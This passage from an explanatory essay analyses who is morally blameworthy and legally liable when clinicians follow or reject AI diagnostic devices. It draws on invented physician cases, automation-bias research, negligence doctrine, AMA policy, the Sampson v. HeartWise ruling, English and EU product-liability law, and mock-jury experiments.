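| Dr. Diaz | It finds 90% of bleeds | 2.7% | Sent the patient home |
| Dr. Evans | It finds 70% of thin bleeds | 7.7% | Ordered a second scan |

Dr. Cole meets both conditions for blame. She had time to act differently, and she was ignorant because she left a short, prominent warning unread. She is to blame even if the device would have missed so thin a bleed in an adult too, and the patient's age therefore had nothing to do with the error. If she had read the warning, she would have had no reason to let the missing flag reassure her, and her own reading of the scan would have justified a second one. She would be blameless for how she relied on the device only if she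 would have dismissed the line on the scan even without it, and in that case she may still be to blame for misreading the scan.

Dr. Diaz could easily have ordered a second scan, so she had control, but the evidence she had supported sending the patient home. Even if she should have suspected that the device, like people, has more trouble finding thin bleeds, a vague suspicion would not have justified a second scan. She would have had to put the device's sensitivity for thin bleeds below 82%, and she had no figure to go on. She is not to blame, but she is still answerable. She owes the family an account of what happened, and she should report the case so that someone measures how often the device misses thin bleeds.

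Dr. Evans knew more than either of the others, so she would be the most blameworthy if only knowledge mattered. But at 40 seconds per scan, she reads 90 scans an hour. Suppose nine of them show a faint mark, and she needs four extra minutes for each to tell whether it is a harmless streak or a line like this one. Those nine would take 36 minutes, leaving 24 minutes, or about 16 seconds per scan, for the basic reading of all 90. She could have given this patient more time, but she could not have done so for every patient who needed it.

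Time pressure also strengthens automation bias. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce workload, and clinicians may reduce it by checking the output less carefully. A physician interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* predicted, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore."

How much blame Dr. Evans deserves therefore depends on what else she could have done. Lack of time is a weak excuse if she could have sent doubtful scans to a colleague with one click. It is a strong excuse if no colleague was available and she had told her managers that the pace was unsafe. If she had accepted the pace for years without complaint, she bears some blame for that, though less than whoever set the pace.

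### A puzzle about disagreeing with an equal

Mishra describes a physician who has never thought about what to do when she and a device disagree. They are equally good at diagnosing this case. She keeps her own diagnosis because she hastily assumes that a doctor may stand by her view when an equal disagrees. The device turns out to be right, and the patient is harmed.

The physician seems blameworthy because she formed her belief so carelessly. Mishra compares her to a bystander who slaps a choking person on the back and makes things worse. Some doctors might have done the same for medical reasons, but the bystander acted on a hunch. Similarly, some philosophers think a person may keep her view when a peer disagrees, but they have studied the arguments and the physician has not.

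Some of these philosophers defend the view by appealing to the intuition that people should trust themselves and not be spineless. The physician's belief rests on the same intuition, so it is unclear why their belief is justified and hers is not.

Mishra offers three possible solutions. The first is to say that she is still to blame, because the philosophers also weighed the objections to their intuition. The second is to accept that she was not ignorant, which may mean that there is no real expertise about such disagreements. The third is to drop or refine the requirement that her belief come from the kind of reasoning an expert would use.

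The last is the most promising, because the physician's policy can be judged by what it does for patients. Suppose she and the device are each right in 80 of 100 cases and both right in 70. Each is then right in ten cases where the other is wrong, so if she always keeps her own diagnosis when they disagree, she will be right exactly as often as if she always switches. In this case, switching would have saved the patient, but she had no more reason to trust the device's diagnosis than her own. If she had no time to find out more and the two possible mistakes were equally serious, her choice was as good as the alternative, and the harm was bad luck.

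Her haste matters if it made her miss a better option. Since she is right in no more than half of her disagreements with the device, she should order another test or call a colleague if she has time. If one mistake would be much worse than the other, she should guard against the worse one, whichever diagnosis she believes. If the device were right in nine disagreements out of ten, she could have learned from a moment's inquiry that keeping to her own view was a mistake. In each of these cases she could be to blame for the harm, because a reasonable physician, even one who had never studied philosophy, would have acted differently.

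### Blame for choosing the device

Even if Dr. Diaz could not have known that the device was wrong about this patient, she knew when she began using it that it would sometimes be wrong. Perhaps she is to blame for relying on something she could not fully understand. If so, partial understanding would never excuse a clinician, because she could always have chosen not to use the device.

It is often doubtful whether a clinician chose to use an AI system. Smith and colleagues describe a physician whose national health authority has approved a system, whose hospital has paid for it, whose insurer expects her to use it, and whose patient has asked for it. She may be formally free to refuse, but each of these pressures makes refusal harder. The company that made the system was under no comparable pressure to sell it.

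A clinician who does choose freely may choose well. In the earlier example with independent errors, following up whenever either the physician or the device found a bleed prevented nine in ten of the misses she would have made alone. A physician who adopts that rule on good evidence is not to blame for the few bleeds it still misses, even if a negative result from the device occasionally reassures her about a patient whose bleed she would otherwise have caught. Choosing to leave the device off would have harmed more people.

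Blame can be traced back to a clinician's decision to use an AI device only if that decision was unreasonable. It would be unreasonable to use the device on patients its manufacturer had excluded, or to ignore a warning that it was failing. It might also be unreasonable for her to choose the device herself without any evidence that it worked. She is more likely to do this when she opens a language model on her own phone than when she uses software her hospital has tested and told her to use. A clinician who picks a tool without being asked to takes on more responsibility for finding out whether it is safe.

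Premise 1 therefore needs a small correction. A clinician can be to blame even if she could not have done better when she saw the output, provided she could have put herself in a better position earlier and should have known to do so. Dr. Cole could have read the warning months before, and Dr. Evans could perhaps have objected to the pace. With this correction the premise is plausible, but it excuses fewer clinicians than it first seemed to.

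### The nearest human and the superhuman demand

The physician is usually the person closest to the patient when something goes wrong, and her name is on the decision. This can put her in what the researcher Madeleine Elish named a "moral crumple zone," where a human operator takes the blame for a failure that others helped to cause. The operator protects the makers of the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Smith and colleagues argue that software companies put clinicians in this position when they say that a product only informs decisions and that the doctor makes them.

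Physicians interviewed about prostate cancer said that responsibility ultimately stays with them, but they pointed out that they do not control how AI systems are designed or work. One physician would have liked developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that people feel less responsible when their control is only nominal. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. How responsible people feel is poor evidence of how responsible they are, since a careless person may feel innocent. Still, what these participants reported closely matches the two conditions for blame. The paper recommends making clear in advance what overseers are responsible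 for, so that they don't become scapegoats.

In 2025 Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the demands on physicians are close to superhuman. In a statement quoted by Patient Safety Learning, Patil describes doctors as being forced "to flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain". According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's summary, they reason that hospitals are adopting AI faster than governments can pass laws about its use. Hospitals expect doctors to make fewer errors by relying on AI, they argue, but leave doctors to work out when to defer to it and when to override it. Doctors therefore risk relying on it too much or too little, often without being able to see why it gave its output. Yet research they cite finds that people consistently regard physicians as more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators when AI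 contributes to harm.

The article is a short opinion piece, and its prediction that this burden will cause burnout and more errors still needs testing. Its argument about blame is strongest against the demand for flawless judgment. The experiments on automation bias support this point, since even physicians trained to question a language model's output missed many planted errors. But much of what clinicians can do to rely on a device well takes no special judgment, so they cannot claim that it is superhuman. Dr. Cole only had to read a notice. A physician can record her own reading first, or follow a hospital rule about when to get a second reading.

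Smith and colleagues describe a "no-win dilemma" in which a clinician is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a right one, although she cannot tell whether the output is right. This would be a true dilemma only if fault depended on the outcome. If fault depends on the evidence she had, at least one of her options is always reasonable, and she is not to blame for taking it. The dilemma does describe the position of a clinician whose colleagues, patients or employers judge her by results.

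Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want hospitals to take over part of the task. They suggest checklists for assessing AI output, records of where a device has helped or failed, and simulations in which doctors can practise. These measures would ease the burden on doctors but also leave them with fewer excuses. If a hospital has told its doctors which outputs to distrust and given them time to check, a doctor who ignores the advice is in much the same position as Dr. Cole.

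### Clinician, developer, hospital or nobody

On the traditional view, the clinician remains responsible for whatever she approves. According to *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), accountability usually follows the decision-maker, so it stays with a clinician who reviews and endorses an output. Smith and colleagues set out the case for this view before rejecting it. A clinician in charge of a patient has always had to combine advice from many sources and spot the mistakes in it, and acting on bad advice is her failure. Holding her responsible gives patients one person to turn to and gives her a reason to be careful.

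The view is right about answerability but often wrong about blame. Blaming a clinician assumes that she could have spotted the mistake, and Dr. Diaz could not have. Keeping a clinician in charge just to have someone to hold responsible may also be bad for patients. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. If that is true of a medical task, a hospital that required a physician's approval would be accepting worse care for the sake of clearer responsibility.

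If the clinician is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. Robert Sparrow later raised the same problem for autonomous weapons. Both worried that nobody can control or predict what such a machine will do, and that the machine cannot be responsible. Ammeling and colleagues point out that this worry doesn't quite fit a physician who uses a device as one source of evidence and makes the final decision. They think a gap can still arise, because opacity limits how well she can interpret the output and explain it to her patient. Because so many people have contributed to the device, each can also pass responsibility to another.

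Mishra distinguishes weak gaps from strong ones. In a weak gap, everyone followed the accepted standards, but the standards were out of date. Dr. Diaz's case would be a weak gap if it was already known that developers should test such devices separately on thin bleeds, but the profession had not yet adopted the practice. In a strong gap, everyone followed the best possible standards and the patient was harmed anyway. Medicine has always had strong gaps, as when a patient dies of a known complication after a well-performed operation. Medicine has no obvious counterpart to Sparrow's claim that someone must be responsible for every death in war.

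Better care can even widen the gap. Suppose 100 patients a year are harmed under a hospital's old practice, 70 of them through somebody's fault. With a device and a good rule for using it, 60 are harmed, ten of them through somebody's fault. The number harmed with nobody to blame rises from 30 to 50, but 40 fewer patients are harmed overall. Mishra says it would be "backwards" to give up such an improvement to close the gap. He does see a real objection if the harm falls mostly on one group of patients, and he worries that gaps could encourage negligence or leave injured patients without compensation.

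One proposal for closing such gaps is for a person of sufficiently high standing to accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque. A hospital's medical director could promise to explain every error the device contributes to and to see that the patient gets help. This would make her answerable but not blameworthy, because a person can agree to take the blame for something without having done wrong.

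Smith and colleagues argue that clinicians and developers should share responsibility. In their view, a company that builds a system to influence patients' care takes on a duty of care towards those patients, as a clinician does. The company acts voluntarily, and it can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that clinicians will sometimes fail to notice. A warning to check every output doesn't remove the company's responsibility, since the company sells the system as able to find things clinicians cannot.

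Their main example is a system that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. Researchers had trained it on records in which patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The system therefore treated asthma as a sign of low risk. No hospital ever used it, but if one had, a busy doctor might have sent home a patient who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the developer responsible, even if neither could predict every output. The doctor should have known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the developer should have checked what the system had learned.

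The case for sharing responsibility is weaker when the error is subtle. A company's blame should depend on whether it could have found and reduced the risk with reasonable effort, not merely on whether it could foresee that some outputs would be wrong. If foresight were enough, Dr. Diaz would be to blame too, since she could foresee the same thing, and drug makers would be to blame for every known side effect. The manufacturer of Dr. Diaz's system probably could have found and reduced the risk by reporting results for thin and thick bleeds separately. Smith and colleagues accept that a company that takes such steps may protect itself from blame. They also concede that it would be nearly impossible to identify which employee caused a particular error, so they hold the company responsible as a group. Each party's share would vary from case to case, ideally according to criteria they had agreed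 on before anyone used the system.

The hospital also shares responsibility. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* notes that accountability depends on what each party can know and control, and that the American Medical Association has proposed dividing responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. A hospital can choose between devices, test them on its own patients and decide how long its doctors have for each scan. It can also see patterns across thousands of patients that no single physician could notice. It therefore often meets the control and epistemic conditions better than the physician does.

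Blaming "the system" need not excuse individuals or leave nobody with a reason to change, because a hospital acts through its managers as well as its clinicians. If the manager who allowed Dr. Evans 40 seconds per scan knew that the device missed three in ten thin bleeds, and could have hired another reader or slowed the queue, then he had the knowledge and control that blame requires. A hospital that could do neither would have a better excuse, though it could still have told its doctors not to assume that an unflagged scan was clear.

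## Negligence and liability when a clinician follows or rejects a device

Several people may share the blame for a missed bleed, but only those whom the law holds liable have to compensate the patient. Patients who sue clinicians usually claim negligence. They must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused them harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

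### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A duty of care is rarely hard to establish when the defendant is a clinician, because physicians owe reasonable care to the patients they treat. It is less clear what the developer of a device owes to a patient it has never dealt with.

To decide whether a physician breached her duty of care, a court compares what she did with what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the circumstances. The standard is objective, so it doesn't depend on how hard she tried or what she knew. A newly qualified doctor who lacks the skill her post requires can be liable even if she did her best and deserves no blame.

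Courts usually decide causation with the "but for" test, under which the patient must show that, without the breach, he would more likely than not have avoided the harm. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with a certain kind of bleed recover if doctors treat them at once, but only 30 recover if treatment starts a day late. Of the 70 who don't recover after late treatment, 50 (about 71%) would have recovered with prompt treatment, so a patient among the 70 can pass the test. If only 50 in 100 recovered with prompt treatment, the figure would be 20 out of 70 (29%), and the patient would fail the test even though the delay cut his chance of recovery from 50% to 30%. Many US states allow some compensation for a lost chance of this kind, but English courts have refused it in medical negligence cases.

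Damage is the injury the patient suffers. A physician who never opened her patients' scans would breach her duty to all of them, but those without a bleed would have no injury to claim for.

### What a competent clinician would have known

A clinician's partial understanding of a device matters mainly to whether she breached her duty of care. The standard of care is objective, so her ignorance protects her only if competent colleagues would have been equally ignorant. Dr. Cole, who relied on the device for a nine-year-old despite a printed warning on her workstation, would probably be in breach, since a competent physician would have read the warning. Dr. Diaz would probably not be in breach, because nobody had measured how often the device misses thin bleeds. If someone published that figure and hospitals circulated it, a physician who did the same thing a year later might be negligent.

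Dr. Evans knew about the weakness but had 40 seconds per scan. Courts take circumstances into account and don't expect a doctor in an emergency to work as if she had plenty of time. But Dr. Evans's shortage of time was permanent, and her hospital had created it. Her patient may therefore have a stronger claim against the hospital for running an unsafe service than against her for one hurried reading.

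Professional bodies can influence what counts as competent practice. In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley reports advice from legal scholars that physicians should learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it. If medical colleges taught this to all clinicians, a court could expect them to know it. That would protect patients, but doctors who hadn't followed the advice would lose an excuse.

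### Four cases, under two kinds of usual care

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), is the best-known analysis of physicians' liability when they follow or reject AI advice. The table applies its approach to a man who takes a blood thinner. The physician reads his head CT as clear, but the device flags a bleed. She can follow the flag by stopping the drug until he has a second scan, or reject it by sending him home on the drug. Suppose he has a stroke if she follows a false flag, and the bleed grows if she rejects a correct one.

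| What happens | If usual care ignores the device | If usual care includes the device |
|---|---|---|
| She follows a correct flag | No harm, so no liability | No harm, so no liability |
| She follows a false flag and he has a stroke | Probably liable, because she departed from usual care | Probably not liable, unless she had clear reason to doubt the flag |
| She rejects a correct flag and the bleed grows | Probably not liable, because she kept to usual care | Probably liable, unless she had a good reason to reject it |
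| She rejects a false flag | No harm, so no liability | Perhaps a breach, but no harm and so no liability |

If usual care ignores the device, a competent physician who reads the scan as clear continues the drug. A physician who stops it has to justify the departure, and pointing to the device's flag may not be enough. If usual care includes the device, competent physicians pause the drug when the device raises a flag, and a physician who continues it has to justify doing so. In both cases, the court asks whether the physician acted as a competent physician would have, not whether the device was right. The device's accuracy matters only because it determines who is harmed.

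The outcome is different when the device recommends usual care. A physician who departs from that recommendation to tailor treatment to her patient has a higher risk of being sued if he is harmed, according to HealthExec's report on the analysis. If she follows it and the usual treatment turns out to be wrong for him, she is probably not liable, because she did what her colleagues would have done.

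According to Radiology Business, Price and colleagues conclude that under current law the safest way to use AI is to confirm existing practice, and that this may waste much of its potential. A device is most useful when it disagrees with the physician. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, dismissing every disputed flag meant missing 90 bleeds. The legal pressure to keep to existing practice is weak when following the device means only a second scan, because a needless scan seldom does enough harm to sue over, but much stronger when it means giving an unusual drug or dose.

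While usual care is changing, doctors can't tell which column of the table applies. Price and colleagues think courts will probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from usual care well before they hold physicians liable for rejecting its advice, because this area of law is conservative. If so, there will be a period in which physicians can safely follow or reject the advice. Their 2019 prediction concerns judges, but in the United States juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent. Experiments with mock jurors have tested how they respond to such cases.

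### Why opacity makes the physician the easier target

The device's opacity is often not a major obstacle to a claim against the physician. Another emergency physician can look at the scan and tell the court whether a competent colleague would have noticed the faint line, without anyone having to explain why the device did not flag it.

In a negligence claim against the manufacturer, the patient has to show what was wrong with the software and that a carefully made version would have prevented his injury. Suppose the device misses 30 of every 100 thin bleeds, and proper testing would have produced an improved version that misses 18 of the same 30. The manufacturer's carelessness then accounts for 12 of the 30 misses, or 40%. If there is no other evidence, each of the 30 patients will fail the "but for" test and receive nothing from the manufacturer, because the improved version would more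 likely than not have missed his bleed too.

With software, unlike a drug, an expert could get round this by running the improved version on the patient's own scan to see whether it raises a flag. The patient needs the original scan, a record of which version the hospital was using, and access to the manufacturer's software. He also has to show that the physician would have acted on the flag, which is easier if she recorded her own reading and said what she would do. Mondaq's *AI Liability* (2026), a summary of a legal statement on English law, lists record-keeping among the practical safeguards for companies and professionals. The EU's AI Act requires organizations using high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), but a patient may not consult a lawyer until long after that.

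These difficulties give patients a reason to sue the physician even when the manufacturer was more at fault, because the case against her is easier to prove.

### A heart-screening program in Alabama

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court had to divide responsibility between doctors and a software company in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (available from Justia). Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and Sampson wanted to know whether he had inherited it.

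The clinic, owned by two family doctors, offered up to 31 tests under licence from the company HeartWise. Clinic staff performed the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software compared them with fixed protocols and reported each result as normal or abnormal. Sampson's report put his heart's ultrasound measurements within the normal range. One of the doctors testified that HeartWise did not receive the ultrasound images and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died in October 2015, and a private autopsy found a different congenital condition, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle is abnormally thick.

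His widow sued the clinic, the doctors and HeartWise. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court revived her negligence claim against the clinic and doctors, but only because they had never asked the trial court to rule on it. The Supreme Court therefore didn't decide whether relying on the report was negligent.

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because the company's licence left decisions about patients to the clinic. In the court's view, the company had to enter the data correctly and have accurate protocols in its software, and the widow had not alleged a failure in either. Her complaint also did not allege that HeartWise designed the program negligently. She had accused the company of mistakes in diagnosis and treatment, which were the doctors' work and fell under a state malpractice law that she agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

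Her own experts did little to help this claim. A family doctor criticized HeartWise for calling its program comprehensive when its scope was limited, but he never testified that the report should have flagged a problem with Sampson's heart. A cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a 29-year-old. He expressly said he was not criticizing HeartWise. His point resembles the case against Dr. Cole, since a clinician can be at fault for using a sound tool on a patient it was not made for.

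The widow had more success with her claim that HeartWise had misled her husband. She alleged that its advertising promised to detect serious health risks, and his mother testified that the family had looked at the company's website before he went. The court found enough evidence that he relied on that advertising to let the fraud claim continue. A similar claim against the clinic failed because there wasn't enough evidence that the HeartWise materials in its waiting room had changed what he did.

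Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. That was one reason the negligence claim failed, but the article omits the fraud claim, which the court revived. A company that sells a program to patients as a way to find hidden disease may have trouble convincing a court that the program only assists doctors.

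The case is an imperfect guide to machine learning because HeartWise's software applied fixed rules, which an expert could have examined one by one. But the judgment suggests that a patient suing the developer of a machine-learning device would have to allege that the software itself was inaccurate or badly designed, and find an expert to say so. If the device is opaque, the expert may need extensive tests of its performance to support that opinion.

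### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association set out its position on responsibility in three steps in the autumn of 2026. One was a non-binding framework, released on October 13, for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria resemble the control and epistemic conditions for moral blame.

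Later that month the Association issued a brief on liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities. It argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of how the AI is built and deployed is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require a customer to cover claims made against the vendor, so a hospital may end up paying for a fault in the software.

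The policy that the Association's delegates adopted on November 9 goes further, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended. It also calls for AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, according to Bettelheim. A hospital, insurer or other organization that requires the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy also calls for protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

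Together, the two protections cover both harmful cases in the table. A physician who followed a false flag would say she had used the device as intended, and one who rejected a correct flag would say she had declined to follow it. Read broadly, such laws would leave physicians free to follow or reject outputs carelessly. The argument about blame does not support that, because a physician who dismisses a flag without looking at the scan could have done better and should have known how.

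The protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. Dr. Cole used the device on a child, for whom the manufacturer had not validated it, so she would probably have no protection. Dr. Diaz would have protection but probably wouldn't need it, since she was not negligent. Dr. Evans's protection would depend on whether reading a scan in 40 seconds counts as intended use. If a manufacturer told physicians to verify every output, it could argue that a physician who missed an error had not verified properly and so had not used the device as intended, which would remove the protection when she needed it.

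### Professional negligence in England and Wales

Under the test English courts apply from the 1957 case of *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors in her field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. In the 1997 case of *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that a court may reject such a practice if it does not stand up to logical analysis.

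The test suits a period in which doctors disagree about AI. If one responsible body of physicians pauses a blood thinner whenever the device flags a bleed, and another relies on its own reading, a physician can defend either course, though neither defence is automatic. A physician who follows flags would need colleagues who could justify the practice logically, for instance with figures on how often a disputed flag is right, because the device's output alone would not be enough.

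*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) discusses a paper in which Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organization that protects doctors and other health professionals, called for law reform. According to that paper, clinicians may face allegations of negligence if they reject an appropriate output and the patient is harmed, and they risk becoming the "liability sink" if they follow an inappropriate one. Medical Protection stresses that clinicians have little control over how the system reaches its conclusions and may have only a limited understanding of it.

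Doctors face less legal risk than this suggests, whether they follow or reject a device, because a wrong diagnosis is not necessarily negligent. But a doctor may still spend years defending a claim that eventually fails. Phillips points out that no body of English case law applies negligence to medical AI, so nobody can yet tell doctors, hospitals or manufacturers exactly what standard they have to meet.

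The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, tried to reduce this uncertainty in July 2026 with its final statement on AI harms. The statement is not binding, but judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on other subjects. Its main conclusion, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* (2026), is that existing law can generally deal with such harms. A professional's duty of reasonable care extends to her use of AI. She may be negligent if she uses an unsuitable model, fails to investigate it properly or doesn't check its outputs effectively.

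A clinician may also be negligent if she doesn't use AI at all. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's test, which is whether a reasonable colleague of similar seniority in her field would have used AI in her place. One of the taskforce's examples is a radiologist who does not use an accurate, cost-effective tool for identifying tumours. Under *Bolam*, a radiologist without such a tool still has a defence today if a responsible body of radiologists also works without one and can give logical reasons. Those reasons would become harder to give if several large trials showed that the tool finds more cancers without more false alarms.

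The statement also says that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's errors, as an employer is for an employee's, because the system is not a legal person. But a hospital can be liable if a doctor it employs uses AI negligently. An English patient injured by a hospital doctor therefore usually sues the hospital's trust, the public body that runs it.

### Software and the meaning of "product"

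A patient who cannot prove negligence may still be able to sue over a defective product. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product. The patient has to prove the defect and that it caused the injury, but not that anyone was at fault.

However, the Act may not apply to software by itself. The taskforce concludes that strict liability currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. If a hospital bought a CT scanner with the bleed-detecting program built in, a patient could claim under the Act. If it bought the same program separately and installed it on its own computers, the patient probably could not, although the program would make the same errors. Medical Protection calls this a gap in the law.

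The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review product liability. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, says uncertainty remains about standalone software and about harm without evidence of negligence. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes liability and redress among the gaps in AI law it examines in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

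The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A hospital could therefore have two versions of a device under different rules. An update that substantially modifies an older device can bring it under the new Directive.

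A product is defective under the Directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed does not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a device with 90% sensitivity to find every bleed. A patient would have a better case if the device missed far more thin bleeds than its documents suggested. The manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defence. The defence would probably fail for Dr. Diaz's device, because its manufacturer could have found the weakness by counting thin and thick bleeds separately.

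The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim against the manufacturer of an opaque device. A patient who presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or its link to his injury. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. In such a case, the patient has to show only that the defect, the link or both are likely, and the court must presume whichever he could not prove. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

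Under these rules, disclosure could help the patients in the 12-in-30 example by letting an expert run the improved version on each patient's scan and identify the 12 it would have flagged. Without such a test, the presumption might not apply, because a 40% chance that the improved version would have helped is hard to describe as "likely".

National law, not the Directive, determines whether a clinician was negligent. But if a defective device and a careless physician together cause an injury, the physician's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then recover a share from the physician or the hospital where national law allows.

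### Who should pay

Developers and hospitals can often prevent errors more cheaply than clinicians can. A manufacturer that finds its device misses thin bleeds can correct the software for every hospital at once, whereas each physician has to catch the errors scan by scan. A hospital can test a device on its own patients and withdraw it if it performs poorly. Making these organizations pay for errors gives them a reason to look for them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, makes a similar argument. It finds that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, and concludes that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm.

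The main objection is that a clinician who will never have to pay damages has less reason to check. In the earlier example of shared errors, the device missed ten bleeds in 1,000 scans, and the physician, reading independently, found four. If a new law led her to stop reading the scans carefully, up to four more patients in every 1,000 would go home with an undetected bleed. The manufacturer might pay for those injuries, but it could not have prevented all of them, because no device is perfect.

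How much this matters depends on whether clinicians check a device's output because they fear liability. An insurer or employer usually pays the compensation already, and a clinician has other reasons to take care, including her patients' welfare, her reputation and the risk of losing her licence. Fear of liability can also lead clinicians to defer to a device, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said it would. Pressure cannot make a clinician detect an error she has no means of recognizing.

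Liability can distort a developer's decisions as well. If a manufacturer must pay for missed bleeds but not for needless scans, it has a reason to lower the device's threshold. In the first example, a lower threshold halved the missed bleeds but doubled the false flags. That might be a good trade, but the manufacturer would make it to reduce its own costs, not because it had weighed the harms to patients. Physicians who see twice as many false flags may also start to ignore the device's flags.

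Phillips doubts that the manufacturer should bear all the liability. Patients may find it hard to pursue an AI company that is abroad or insolvent, and they had no say in whether their doctors used its product. She accepts that doctors may lack the time and knowledge to assess a tool, but thinks that whoever buys it for the hospital owes patients and doctors a duty to understand and monitor it. Negligence law can hold liable both a hospital that deployed a device carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated how well it worked.

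The best answer to the objection is to keep clinicians liable only for failing to take precautions they could have taken. A physician could still be liable if she ignored a clear warning, skipped her own reading or broke a sound hospital rule about second scans, but not for missing an error that competent colleagues would also have missed. The ordinary standard of care, properly applied, already makes this distinction. Special legal protection for physicians would add little except protection from the cost and uncertainty of being sued, unless it also excused carelessness.

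Dividing liability in this way is fair to the clinician but can be hard on the patient, who may have to sue a doctor, a hospital and a software company to find out which of them was at fault. The Directive lets him recover all his damages from the manufacturer if the device was defective. If it was not defective and nobody was negligent, as could happen in the few cases where a good device and a careful physician both miss a bleed, he has no claim against any of them. Compensating him would take a no-fault scheme like New Zealand's for treatment injuries, which pays patients without requiring proof of negligence.

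## How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with a device

American juries have hardly ever had to judge a clinician's use of AI. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Only a fraction of malpractice lawsuits of any kind reach a jury, and many more settle. But Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that the two sides negotiate with a jury's likely decision in mind. Researchers therefore ask members of the public to judge clinicians in invented cases as jurors would.

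### A flag the radiologist rejected

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They showed two cases to more than 1,300 people (Medicine@Brown, 2025). In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist misses a lung cancer, and the patient dies after a delay in treatment. There were five versions (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The control version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had a device that either found the abnormality or didn't, and some participants also learned its error rate.

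When the device had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no device and 50.0% when the device had also found nothing. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the device had flagged the cancer, compared with about 64% or 65% in the other two versions. A device that contradicted the radiologist therefore hurt her defence. One that agreed with her did not reliably help it, since in both cases the difference from having no device could easily be due to chance.

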